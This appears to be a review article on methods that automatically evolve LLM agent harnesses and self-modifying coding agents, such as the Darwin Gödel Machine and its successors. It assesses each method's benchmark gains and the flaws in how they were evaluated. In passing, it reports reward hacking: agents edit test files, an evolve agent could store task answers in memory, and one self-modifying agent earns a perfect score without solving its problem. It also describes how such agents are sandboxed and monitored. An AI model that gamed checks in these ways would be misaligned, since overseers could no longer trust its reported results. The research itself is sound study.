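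Reading the code also gives a fair idea of what each part does, though not of all its effects. As a reader would expect, removing the date arithmetic lowered the score on LongMemEval's questions about time, from 80.2% to 60.4%. A less predictable result was that the score on LoCoMo's simple factual questions rose from 86.2% to 90.5% when the program stopped sorting questions. Behaviour can also change with the model. One LoCoMo program labelled "last week" with the date of the conversation and left the model to count back. This worked with GPT-4.1 mini, but the Qwen3 model usually gave the date of the conversation, and accuracy on questions about time fell from 79.8% to 43.8%. With the cost-aware program, which worked out the date beforehand, accuracy fell only to 70.9%.

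With Qwen3.5-27B, MemCodex also gives the agent a "latent memory", a block of numbers that a related network computes from the conversation. This adds 2.0 points, but people cannot read it to find a particular fact or check where the fact came from.

Fixed rules around the search give designers some control. No variant of MemCodex can alter the raw conversation or cut the link between a summary and its source. But keeping the raw conversation unchanged makes it harder to honor a user's request to forget something, because the original words remain after the summary is deleted. An engineer would have to add deletion to the fixed part of the system and then remove everything derived from those words, including their traces in the latent memory.

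## Harnesses evolved from a minimal start

MemEvolve, MAPE and MemCodex searched over an agent's memory and left the rest of its harness unchanged. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a search edit nearly everything around the model. The search starts from a coding agent whose only tool is a shell. This agent has no stored lessons, sub-agents or middleware (code that runs between the model's steps, for example to check the work before a run ends). They kept the starting agent small so that they could credit any gain to the search and not to a harness that already suited the benchmark.

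### How one round of the search works

The search uses Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, and GPT-5.4 plays every role. Each round has five steps.

1. The current harness attempts every task at least twice.
2. The system compares the results with the predictions attached to the previous round's edits, and undoes edits that did not help.
3. A debugging agent reads the execution records, which can run to millions of tokens. It reports why each task succeeded or failed, then summarises the reports.
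4. An "evolve agent" reads the summary, consults the original records where necessary and edits the harness. For each edit it writes down the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
5. The system saves the new version in git and keeps track of the best scorer so far.

For example, if the agent kept declaring the leap-year bug fixed without running the tests, the evolve agent might add middleware that keeps a run open until the tests have run. It would predict that the task will pass in the next round, and the system could remove the middleware if the task failed. The evolve agent builds each new harness from the previous one, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of self-modifying agents.

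The evolve agent can change seven kinds of file: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills (instructions for particular kinds of work), sub-agent settings and long-term memory. It cannot change the tests, the run records or the model's settings, which prevents some obvious forms of score gaming, such as disabling the tests or switching to a better model. It could still write the solution to a particular task into memory.

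Evolution also starts from slightly more than the seed. During the first round, a separate "explore agent" collects a few skills from public coding agents and the harness's own source code, and the evolve agent may later keep, change or delete them.

### What the evolved parts contributed

Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9% on the same tasks, but it did slightly better than the evolved harness on the 30 hard ones. Lin and colleagues put one evolved part at a time into the seed to find out where the gain came from.

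| Part added to the seed | What the search had written | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 12 lessons about awkward cases | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | A 1,364-line shell tool that shows hints from nearby files | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware | A forced check before the run ends | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | The complete evolved harness | 77.0% | +7.3 |

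All these figures are for Terminal-Bench 2. Barbaste and colleagues cite the component results next to a score of 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That score seems to be a mistake, because Lin and colleagues report 75.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and 71.9% is Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2.

The changes are small. Of 89 tasks, the agent solved two fewer with the evolved prompt, two more with the middleware, three more with the tools and five more with the memory. Chance could easily account for the smaller changes, so the table is weak evidence that evolved prompts do harm. The prompt may also have done worse because it was tested alone, since the search wrote its rules for an agent that had the other three parts.

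The gains from the three positive changes add up to 11.1 points, more than the whole harness gained. On the hard tasks, the agent solved 63.3% with memory alone and 53.3% with the complete harness. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, the middleware and the prompt all push the agent to re-check its work, so it uses up turns on repeated checks. An engineer comparing the parts might have noticed the duplication. The search maximised a total score dominated by 55 medium tasks, on which the complete harness did best.

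The recorded predictions directly measure how well the evolve agent could predict the effects of its edits. About 34% of the fixes it predicted occurred, and it had predicted 51% of the fixes that occurred, with both rates roughly five times those for random guesses. It was much worse at predicting failures. Only 12% of the failures it predicted occurred, and it had predicted 11% of those that occurred, about twice the random rates. A model can therefore give a good reason for an edit and still be poor at predicting what else the edit will break, so testing after each round is essential.

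Lin and colleagues then tested the finished harness, unchanged, in new settings. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.6% of the 500 issues, only two more than the seed (75.2%), but used 12% fewer tokens. With models from three other families, it beat the seed by 5 to 10 points, but these tests used the same 89 tasks that had guided the search. The gains evidently do not depend on one model, though they may still depend on those tasks.

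### Meta-Harness and the use of execution records

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the search to the agent that proposes changes, which is Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent has a folder containing the code, scores and execution records of every earlier harness. It can build on any of them, so there is a population but no rule for choosing parents. A typical search starts from existing hand-designed harnesses, not a minimal seed, and tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

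Access to the raw records made a large difference. In a text-classification experiment by Lee and colleagues, the median harness reached 34.6% accuracy when the proposer had only code and scores, 34.9% when it also had model-written summaries, and 50.0% when it had access to the full records. Records can show where a harness failed as well as that it failed, which makes credit assignment easier. In one search, two candidates that combined structural changes with a new prompt both did worse than their predecessors. The proposer identified the new prompt as the likely cause, tested the structural changes without it, and then settled on a safer addition that became the best candidate.

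Two of the three experiments used held-out tests. In classification, the selected harness scored 48.6% on new examples, compared with 40.9% for ACE, a leading method for building up a prompt from experience, and used less than a quarter as much context. In mathematics, the search used 250 practice questions to develop a way to retrieve solved problems. On 200 new questions, this method scored an average of 4.7 points higher than no retrieval across five models, but only 1.3 points higher than BM25 keyword ranking.

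The third experiment used the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for the search and the final score. With Claude Opus 4.6, the evolved harness reached 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the hand-designed harnesses it started from. Lee and colleagues defend this use of the benchmark by treating it as a problem on which to discover a good configuration. They note that rival teams also tune their harnesses to it, and argue that setting tasks aside for the final score would leave too little feedback. They also searched the evolved code for text that gave away particular tasks. These arguments are reasonable for comparing tuned harnesses, but they don't show whether the harness would help with a new task, because a rule can look general and still help with only one task in the set.

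### One recipe in eight languages

In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted Lin and colleagues' method to study what evolved harnesses contain. Their search edits the prompt, workflow hooks, memory and tools, starting with a short prompt, a shell as the only tool, and no hooks or memory. It keeps one current version, with no population or branches, and reverts changes that make results worse. They ran three rounds for each combination of eight programming languages and three models. Each search used 20 software issues, and they tested the results on a separate 50.

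The evolved harnesses beat the seed in most of the 24 combinations and matched or beat mini-SWE-agent in 14. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they came first in every language except Python. They brought no gain in Python with any model, and little gain in any language with GPT-5-mini.

Yang and colleagues argue that the harnesses mostly correct avoidable mistakes by a model that can already do the work. The most common mistakes were submitting code that did not compile, editing test files and finishing without running the relevant test. Code that did not compile made up 70% of the detected mistakes in C++ but under 10% in Go. In Python the models already avoided such mistakes, which would explain why the harnesses did not improve results there. GPT-5-mini also made few of them and failed mainly because it could not find or repair the fault. However, each model both solved the issues and edited its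 own harness, so GPT-5-mini may simply have been bad at editing its harness.

The same working habits recur across languages: leaving the tests alone, compiling before submitting and running the failing test. The commands, file paths and build tools used to carry them out hardly overlap, and 20% to 40% of each harness is specific to its language's tools. When Yang and colleagues moved harnesses unchanged between languages, 18 of 20 transfers beat the seed, but 14 did worse than a harness evolved for the new language. A single harness distilled from all the evolved harnesses recovered 48% to 68% of the original gains in Java, C++ and TypeScript.

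An experienced programmer could have written down the shared habits without a search. The search was more useful for finding which habit a given model lacked in a given language, and which command would correct it. Some of its findings are specific to the benchmark. For example, an agent that edits a test file fails because its change conflicts with the hidden tests that the benchmark installs afterwards. In a real project, the maintainers might want a new test along with the fix.

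### Five attempts with the same harness

A search gives the agent many attempts at its practice tasks, and repeated attempts raise the number of solved tasks even if the harness stays the same. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to use five attempts per task.

- **Parallel sampling** makes five independent attempts with the starting harness and picks one.
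- **Sequential refinement** makes five attempts in a row with the starting harness, each informed by a summary of the one before.
- **Harness evolution** tries five successive versions of a harness shared by all tasks, using Lin and colleagues' method.
- **Harness scaling** revises the harness separately for each task, between one attempt and the next.

All four started from the shell-only seed and used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. In one condition, the agent had to judge its own work. In the other, the benchmark's tests showed whether each attempt had succeeded and determined the final answer. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

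| Method | Without tests | With tests: reported first-attempt score | With tests: at least one success in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | not applicable |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did no better than keeping the seed harness unchanged. With GPT-5.4, it lowered the score from 75.3% to 69.7%, perhaps because the agent misjudged which of its attempts had failed.

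When tests are available, comparing 82.0 with 69.7 exaggerates the difference between the methods. For parallel sampling, the tests had already picked a successful attempt out of five, so its 82.0 is not really a first-attempt score. The evolved harness scored 69.7 with only one attempt. When both methods get credit for any success in five attempts, the gap shrinks to three points.

Comparing 69.7 with 67.6 gives a better measure of the harness itself, since both figures come from single attempts. The evolved design gained 2.1 points, which is within the range of chance. Wang and colleagues measured the starting harness twice with GPT-5.4 mini, averaging two runs each time, and got 59.4% and 56.9%, a difference of 2.5 points.

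Lin and colleagues' search had more resources than Wang and colleagues' version of it. Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds with at least two attempts per task. Wang and colleagues tried five harnesses with one attempt each, and switched off the explore agent to avoid importing solutions already fitted to the benchmark. A larger budget did not change the results much. With Claude Opus 4.6 and a budget of ten attempts, the evolved harness scored 73.6% on a single attempt, compared with 68.5% for the seed. Parallel sampling solved 88.7% of tasks at least once, and harness evolution solved 86.5%.

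### How repeated attempts can pass for a better design

Suppose an agent always solves 60 tasks out of 100, has a 30% chance on each of another 26 and never solves the remaining 14. A single attempt at each task solves 60 + 0.3 × 26 = 67.8 on average. If the agent makes five independent attempts and a test picks out any success, the expected total is

60 + 26 × (1 − 0.7⁵) = 81.6.

These invented numbers are close to the real results for one attempt and for parallel sampling, even though the harness never changes. A five-round search also attempts each task five times, but edits the harness between rounds. Unless someone also runs the unedited harness five times, the additional successes seem to come from the edits.

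A search can also raise the score on a later single attempt by saving information from earlier ones. In one run of harness scaling, the agent's first attempt miscounted the tokens in a dataset. The search then wrote the dataset's details and the correct code pattern into the prompt, and the next attempt succeeded, though it was effectively a second attempt with notes. According to Wang and colleagues, most edits recorded fixes of this kind and rarely helped with the hardest tasks.

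The highest score among several versions is usually partly luck. If ten harnesses were all as good as the invented agent, and each attempted 89 tasks twice, the highest score would typically be about 2.7 points above their average. If Lin and colleagues reported the score from the same runs they used to pick the winner, luck of this size could account for more than a third of their 7.3-point gain.

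Parallel sampling needs extra attempts on every new task, a drawback that is easy to miss in benchmark results. Over 1,000 future tasks, it needs 5,000 attempts. An evolved harness needs 445 attempts for the search (five versions on 89 tasks) and then 1,000 for the new tasks. Parallel sampling also gains only about 4 points, instead of 14, when there are no tests to pick the right answer. A reusable harness could therefore be the better choice even with a smaller gain per task, provided that it helps with tasks that weren't used in the search.

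Wang and colleagues checked this by splitting the benchmark. They used 45 tasks for the search, 10 to choose which version to keep and 34 as a held-out test. The average test score across the three models was 63.2% both before and after the search. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With only 34 test tasks and two runs per model, the test could have missed a real gain of three or four points, and ten tasks are too few to choose a harness reliably. Still, the result is consistent with that of Lin and colleagues, who found a difference of only two issues on SWE-bench Verified.

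Yang and colleagues did find gains on held-out issues, probably because their tasks were more alike. Issues in one programming language share build tools and a scoring method, so a lesson from one often applies to the next. Terminal-Bench includes tasks as different as repairing a damaged database and compiling a verified compiler.

### Why games gave better results

Wang and colleagues suspected that the harness can make little difference on Terminal-Bench, because a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve, so they tried harness scaling on games. On ARC-AGI-3, a player's score for a level depends on the square of the ratio of human actions to the player's own, so taking twice as many actions as a person earns a quarter of the credit. The baseline was sequential refinement with VISTA, a harness built for such games, with its memory switched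 off.

| Harness on 25 public games | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Agent can change its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent can also write tools, skills and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Changing the whole harness raised the score by about 80% with both models. One game requires matching small symbols. GPT-5.6 Terra misread their size, and with memory alone it used 1,415 actions trying combinations and cleared one of six levels. When it could write tools, it made one that read the exact pixels and another that compared the symbols under rotation and reflection. It then finished all six levels in 256 actions.

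The budget was 2,000 game actions, not counting reasoning or tool runs. The agents ran their own tools well over 100 times per game, so the comparison matched moves but not computation. On EdgeBench, where agents write programs that play games such as NetHack, both methods had 12 hours, including time spent editing the harness. Harness scaling beat sequential refinement by 13% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5% with GPT-5.4, or about 11% on average. It did better in seven of the ten combinations of game and model.

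Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to three conditions: the games are hard enough to leave room for improvement, they require adapting to unfamiliar rules, and they provide detailed feedback during play. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not vary the conditions separately. The room for improvement may not last, since VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5 and no evolved tools beyond memory.

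The gains also do not support evolving one harness for many tasks, because each agent adapted its harness to a single game and started from a well-engineered design. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent could write a new tool whenever it saw a need, without testing alternatives, so the process was more like an engineer improving equipment on the job than selection from a population.

### A held-out test with a minimal seed

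*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains for shared harnesses. Nine models tried to improve a seed harness that had only a shell and a way to submit answers, while a fixed model did the tasks. The nine models could test their changes on 160 tasks, and 448 others were held out. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the held-out score by 16.6 points, from 29.7 to 46.3, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 45.8. A hand-designed harness scored 47.5.

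About four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from search tasks, where its score rose from 11.7 to 44.5. The seed had no dedicated web search tools, so the model largely added what an engineer would have included from the start. Its score on office tasks, which need specialised procedures, rose only 3.2 points. Many of the models found a good structure early and made harmful changes in later rounds.

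Huang and colleagues also chose tasks on which the harness was likely to matter. They ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 previously evolved harnesses, dropped those where better harnesses did not tend to score higher, and favoured those where harness quality and score were most strongly linked. The gains are therefore weak evidence of how much harnesses would help on an ordinary mixture of tasks. Four models had produced the 12 harnesses. Three of those models were also in the main test, and they took the top three places. They may be the best at writing harnesses, or the selection may have favoured tasks that suit the kind of harness they write.

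The harnesses improved results on a separate test set of tasks not used to evolve them, which answers one of Wang and colleagues' objections. The objection about budgets remains, because Huang and colleagues did not report how the seed would have done with repeated attempts. On the search tasks, though, more attempts would probably have been a poor substitute for a usable search tool.

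## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

Lin and colleagues' search keeps one current harness, and a separate agent edits it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents edit their own code, and almost any earlier version can become the parent of the next. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* and test it on coding tasks. Clune, who had argued for AI-generating algorithms in 2019, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

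The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Goedel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can give such proofs for real agents, because the value of a change, such as a new search tool, depends on how the model responds to it. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite on a benchmark instead.

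### How one iteration works

The seed is a coding agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, a shell and a simple editor. The editor can only show or overwrite a whole file, so changing one comparison in the date library with it would mean rewriting the entire file. From this seed, the system runs 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, which at first contains only the seed.
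2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement to the agent and writes it up like a bug report.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, and the result is the child.
4. On SWE-bench Verified, the child attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two attempts another 140.

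A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the SWE-bench run, 51% of the children met these conditions.

The selection rule gives each agent *i* a weight

*w*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*α*ᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*ᵢ),

where *α*ᵢ is the share of tasks it solved and *n*ᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds two agents. One solves 50% of tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The other solves only 30% but has no children, so its weight is about 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. The weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent, with a 54% chance.

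Agents can rewrite their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the model, the benchmark, the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the procedure for diagnosing failures. The diagnostic procedure shows o1 the hidden tests for the failed task, so o1 could in principle suggest changes that fit those tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of such changes.

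### Gains, ablations and cost

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the seed agent. OpenHands, which people designed, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. Because the benchmark has defects, the comparison between the two agents is more informative than either score.

The other benchmark was Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, for which the agents used o3-mini. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller.

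Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed. The table gives each version's success rate in per cent, and the Polyglot rates are based on the 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, before any search | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| No self-improvement: the seed writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
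| Greedy: the best scorer is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

Without an archive, the search achieved almost nothing, because one bad change damaged every later agent. The full system could recover from such changes. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

Self-improvement mattered less, since the search still achieved about three-fifths of the gain on both benchmarks when the unchanged seed wrote all the changes. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the full system's ten-point lead there is probably not just luck. But the versions had unequal budgets. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, whereas each of the two main ablations cost about $10,000.

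Selection added features familiar to engineers. The new editor can show part of a file and replace one piece of text, but only if the old text occurs exactly once. Claude Code's edit tool has the same rule, which may have been in the training data of the model that wrote the new editor. The agent also gained a check on its own patch, and it starts again if the patch is empty or changes only test files, up to three attempts in all. Later versions generate several solutions and use a model to choose the best. These features use more computation per task, and Zhang and colleagues note that the better agents generally cost more to run.

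The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. On SWE-bench, the evolved agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. On Polyglot, the agent evolved with o3-mini raised the two Claude models' scores by only 1.2 and 1.3 points, about three tasks each. The changes found in the Polyglot search may have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that were smaller in the Claude models.

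### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent with a better coding score is also better at improving itself, since self-improvement is also a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They judge an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

In an invented example, agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and has three children that solve 24 each. Agent B solves 24 and has two children that solve 33 each. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula gives A the higher weight, 0.125 compared with 0.090. Pooling results over each clade (an agent and its descendants) reverses the order, because A's clade solved 102 of 240 attempts (42.5%) and B's solved 90 of 180 (50%). B therefore seems the better starting point for further changes, even though A itself solves more tasks.

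According to *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, knowing the true value of a clade would be enough, under certain assumptions, to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the search can only estimate this value, and for an agent without children it bases the estimate on the agent's own score. The method still beat earlier self-improving agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, and used fewer CPU hours. When run on GPT-5, an agent that it had evolved with GPT-5 mini matched the best verified results of human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite.

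*Beneath the Surface* (2026) suggests that a candidate's current score is a reasonable guide to its future improvement on coding tasks but a poor one elsewhere. On coding tasks, selecting by score identified the candidate that would improve most in more than 55% of cases, compared with 25% for random choice. On general tasks, it did worse than random choice.

### Parents that share experience

In both systems, a parent learns only from its own history. If an agent in one branch of the archive develops a good search tool, agents in other branches have to develop it again. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) lets parents share what they have learned.

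Each iteration selects two parents and produces two children. The parents are the agents with the highest values of

*α* × √*novelty*,

where *α* is again the success rate. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets solved by its four most similar rivals. For example, an agent with a success rate of 60% and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.12, while one with 50% and 0.09 scores 0.15 and ranks higher. Both parents then see a common pool of records, which contains each parent's code changes and its attempt at a task it failed. Each parent uses the pool to write its own child.

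Weng and colleagues compared the group method with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both methods used the same models and produced the same number of agents, and each cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench. The group method reached 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and 68.3%. The rise from the initial 20.0% on SWE-bench is harder to interpret, because both searches switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through.

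The archives suggest why sharing helped. Weng and colleagues identified nine tool features that drove the improvements. The best agent from the group method had eight of them, compared with five for the best agent from the other search. That search had also discovered the remaining four, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent.

Weng and colleagues also deliberately broke some agents. The group method repaired them in 1.4 iterations on average, compared with 5 for the baseline. This test favoured the group method because the second parent was always a working relative of the broken agent, and the broken agent could learn from its records.

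### Making the improvement procedure editable

Even when agents share experience, humans still design the procedure for improving them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) puts this procedure in the code that agents can rewrite. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies both parts. The design is meant for tasks other than coding, such as the paper's example of writing poetry, where getting better at the task does not make an agent better at editing its own code.

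One successor keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. It made similar gains on Polyglot, although nobody had tailored its improvement procedure to coding. It also improved at reviewing research papers and designing reward functions for robots, including on held-out tasks. Its meta agents gave themselves persistent memory and a way to track the performance of earlier versions.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that these experiments separate skill at a task from skill at improving agents. The experimenters freeze a meta agent and let it generate task agents, then pick the best one on validation tasks and score it on separate test tasks. Meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics produced better agents for grading mathematics solutions, which was new to them. This benefit did not come from transferring the evolved task agents. An improvement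 procedure can therefore improve in a way that carries over to another field.

Evidence from other systems is mixed. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes an experiment with AIDE² that compared two improvers, an agent found by search and one engineered by people. Over three runs each, they ended with scores of 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive. In STOP, an earlier system, an improver that had rewritten itself did better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

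The main Hyperagents experiments also kept the model, the tasks, the scoring and the choice of parents fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### The gap between a population and its best member

A search that produces twenty agents usually delivers one and leaves the rest unused in the archive. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how many more tasks the population as a whole solved than its best member did. In one run of the group method, the gap was 9 of the 60 search tasks. The average gap was about 14 percentage points on both SWE-bench and Polyglot.

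As with the oracle router, part of this gap is probably luck. Yan and colleagues ran one agent from the group method five times on the Polyglot tasks. It solved an average of 92.0% of them per run and solved every task in at least one run, so five attempts by one agent covered as many tasks as the whole population. The gap is therefore an upper limit on what combining the variants' abilities could add.

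Still, the records of other agents can help explain a failure. Yan and colleagues' method, Population-Centered Evolution, chooses two parents as the group method does but gives them evidence from the entire population. When a parent has failed a task, a program tallies the results of all the variants on that task. An agent then compares the successful and unsuccessful runs, writes an observation of at most 60 words and names up to three files that may be responsible. The diagnosing model checks these findings against the parent's own code before proposing a change.

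Seventeen variants had left records of their attempts at one task from the web framework Django. Six had solved the task, ten had submitted an empty patch and one had changed only the tests. Some variants had already allowed more retries, which did not reliably help. Comparing the records led the diagnosing model to examine the code that ends a run, and it found that a run could finish without any check for a patch. The child added this check and a limited number of repair attempts. A model that saw only the parent's record had blamed missed details of the task and suggested more instructions about verification.

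In the comparison with the group method, Yan and colleagues gave both methods the same DeepSeek models, seed harness and schedule of ten generations with two children each. The table gives success rates in per cent, then the tokens used in the entire search.

| Measure | Seed | Group method | Population-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, all 200 tasks | 52.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
| SWE-bench, the 140 held-out tasks among them | 50.0 | 70.0 | 72.9 |
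| SWE-bench, 60 more held-out tasks from 12 projects | 53.3 | 65.3 | 70.3 |
| Polyglot, all 225 tasks | 65.1 | 90.8 | 96.7 |
| Polyglot, the 165 held-out tasks among them | 62.4 | 90.3 | 97.0 |
| Tokens, SWE-bench search | – | 2.98 billion | 1.92 billion |
| Tokens, Polyglot search | – | 0.99 billion | 0.41 billion |

The overall advantage is 3.2 points on SWE-bench and 5.9 on Polyglot. On the 140 held-out SWE-bench tasks, the advantage is four tasks in a single evaluation, which could easily be chance. The 11-task lead on the held-out Polyglot tasks is less likely to be chance. The advantage on the 60 tasks from 12 projects is also more convincing, because it is averaged over five evaluations and most of those projects were not used in the search.

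The success rates in the table are for one evolved agent per method on each benchmark. Yan and colleagues ran each search only twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. On both benchmarks, every population-centred run found a higher-scoring agent than any run of the group method. If the methods were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in six on SWE-bench and one time in twenty on Polyglot. The evidence is therefore fairly good for Polyglot, but the SWE-bench result needs more runs. Yan and colleagues did not compare either method with a seed agent given an equal budget of repeated attempts.

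The new method used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot, even though it tested its agents on more tasks in total. Comparing the whole population used extra tokens, but the evolved agents saved far more by finishing their tasks in much shorter runs. These savings would continue whenever someone used the finished agent.

The average gap between the population and its best member fell from 14.2 to 10.0 points on SWE-bench and from 14.4 to 0.6 on Polyglot. The Polyglot figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the best agent in the main run solved all 60 tasks during the search but averaged 96.0% when Yan and colleagues tested it five more times.

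They also measured how often a child solved a task that neither parent had solved but some earlier variant had. On Polyglot, the rate was 73% with the new method and 45% with the group method. On SWE-bench, the rates were 36% and 33%, and the results of individual runs overlapped, so SWE-bench provides little evidence that children acquired more of the population's abilities with the new method.

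Simple evidence seems to have been enough. In one Polyglot search, the diagnosing model received only the counts of outcomes across the population, and the best agent solved 59 of the 60 tasks. When the model instead received separate summaries of every variant's record but no overall comparison, the best agent solved 56. Each figure comes from one run. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the model can tell from the counts whether a failure is common. A common failure points to a weakness in the harness that most variants share, while an isolated one may be bad luck.

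The largest single-step gains in the three Polyglot runs, of 17 to 19 tasks, also came from parents that scored below the population's median at the time. This supports the Darwin Gödel Machine's policy of keeping agents that are not currently among the best.

### Tracing and containing self-modifying agents

An archive makes a search easier to audit than the final code alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine records every agent's parent and code changes, so a person can find when the new editor appeared, read the change and return to an earlier version. But this record doesn't show which change caused an improvement. Weng and colleagues list the score change that came with each patch in their best agent's history, and one new version of the edit tool came with a gain of 0.01, which is less than one task in 60 and too small to show whether the patch helped.

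Sharing experience makes an agent's history harder to follow. The best agent from the group method drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the Darwin Gödel Machine baseline's best agent. In Population-Centered Evolution, a change can depend on the records of every variant, so a reader needs the evidence behind the change as well as the parent's code.

The finished agents can also become large. To reach its best score on SWE-bench, the group method added 9,663 lines of code, nearly twice the size of the mini-SWE-agent project. Weng and colleagues warn that evolution may produce patches with no clear structure, and systems that people cannot fully understand.

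Some of the added code may be unnecessary. *Beneath the Surface* extracted groups of related changes from evolved agents and added each group to the seed on its own. In a test on banking tasks, the Hyperagents method raised the success rate of one seed harness from 27.4% to 32.6%, but adding just one group of its changes to the seed raised it to 34.4%. With another seed harness, the full evolved agent scored 36.9%, and the seed with one group of changes scored 37.2%. These differences are small, but they suggest that an engineer could remove much of what the search added without lowering the score.

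To contain their agents, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran them all in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, and people monitored the changes. They found no harmful behaviour. But a sandbox does not prevent agents from gaming their scores. In a separate experiment with a goal other than coding performance, one agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem.

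## The Hayek machine: an economy of small programs

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors score whole agents, so a good score does not show which part of an agent produced it. In an artificial economy, each part has its own money and pays other parts for useful work. The system removes parts that lose money.

### Why Holland's rules failed to chain

John Holland pioneered this approach with classifier systems, which he developed from the 1970s onwards. A classifier is a simple rule with a condition and an action. As Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber explain in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, rules whose conditions match a message on a shared list bid for the right to post messages of their own. The highest bidders pay their bids to the rules that set up their conditions one step earlier. Some messages trigger an action, such as moving a robot, and a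 useful action brings in a reward from outside. Holland named the scheme the bucket brigade because money passes back from rule to rule, like buckets along a line of people. A rule that never earns a reward directly can therefore make money by setting up the conditions for one that does.

Classifier systems rarely kept a stable chain of more than a few rules, as Baum and Durdanovic (2000) observe in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*. The difficulty was already familiar by 1988. Grefenstette's *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, published that year, deals with assigning credit when many rules fire between one reward and the next.

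They blame the way payments work. Many rules are active at once and usually share the reward, so a rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action does harm. If two rules steer a robot to its goal while a third slows it down, all three get paid when the robot arrives. Kwee and colleagues point out that Holland's scheme also lets money appear from nothing, so a rule can get richer even though the system has earned no more. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 designs conserved money, but programs could still take it from one another and use it unproductively.

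### Buying and selling the right to act

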